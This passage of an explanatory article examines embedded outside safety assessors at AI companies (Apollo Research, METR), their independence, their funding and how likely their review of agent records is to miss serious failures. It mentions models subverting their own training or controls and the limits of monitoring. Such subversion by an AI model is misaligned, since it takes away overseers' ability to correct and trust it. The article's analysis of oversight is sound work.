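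The other assessors' terms may differ. Apollo Research, which had tested auto mode for Anthropic, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models subvert their own training or controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal. OpenAI had earlier published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but if the finding is that the company's monitoring doesn't work, a delay mainly helps the company, which can announce the repair along with the fault.

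### How independent the assessors are

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors, given that nobody had forced it to admit any, but concluded that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, was much harsher about Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

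Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. METR also has more funding, with about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its August funding update. But the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. An assessor that wants to keep its access has some reason to avoid offending the company that grants it.

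Outside assessors have the opposite interest, since they raise money and win access partly by persuading people that developers need watching. Apollo Research carries out such assessments, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as "urgently needed". It also warns that they may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. To do this for auto mode, METR could choose the dangerous commands, write the reference labels and test careful users as well as tired ones.

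Funding for outside assessors may be harder to arrange than access. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not be a neutral judge of whether AI is safe to adopt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, another possible evaluator for Anthropic, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

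Specialist reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose six assessors each read 100 records of AI agents' work a day for 80 working days, or 48,000 records in all. If one record in 10,000 contains a serious failure, they should come across about five. If they recognised these only as often as Anthropic's testers recognised dangerous commands, they would have about an even chance of noticing none. Specialists looking for failures should do far better, but they will probably still need models to search the records, and those models may miss the same problems as the models they are checking.

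Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such duty in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these mandatory audits add to the voluntary arrangements will depend on who appoints the auditors and who decides how much of their reports the public can read.
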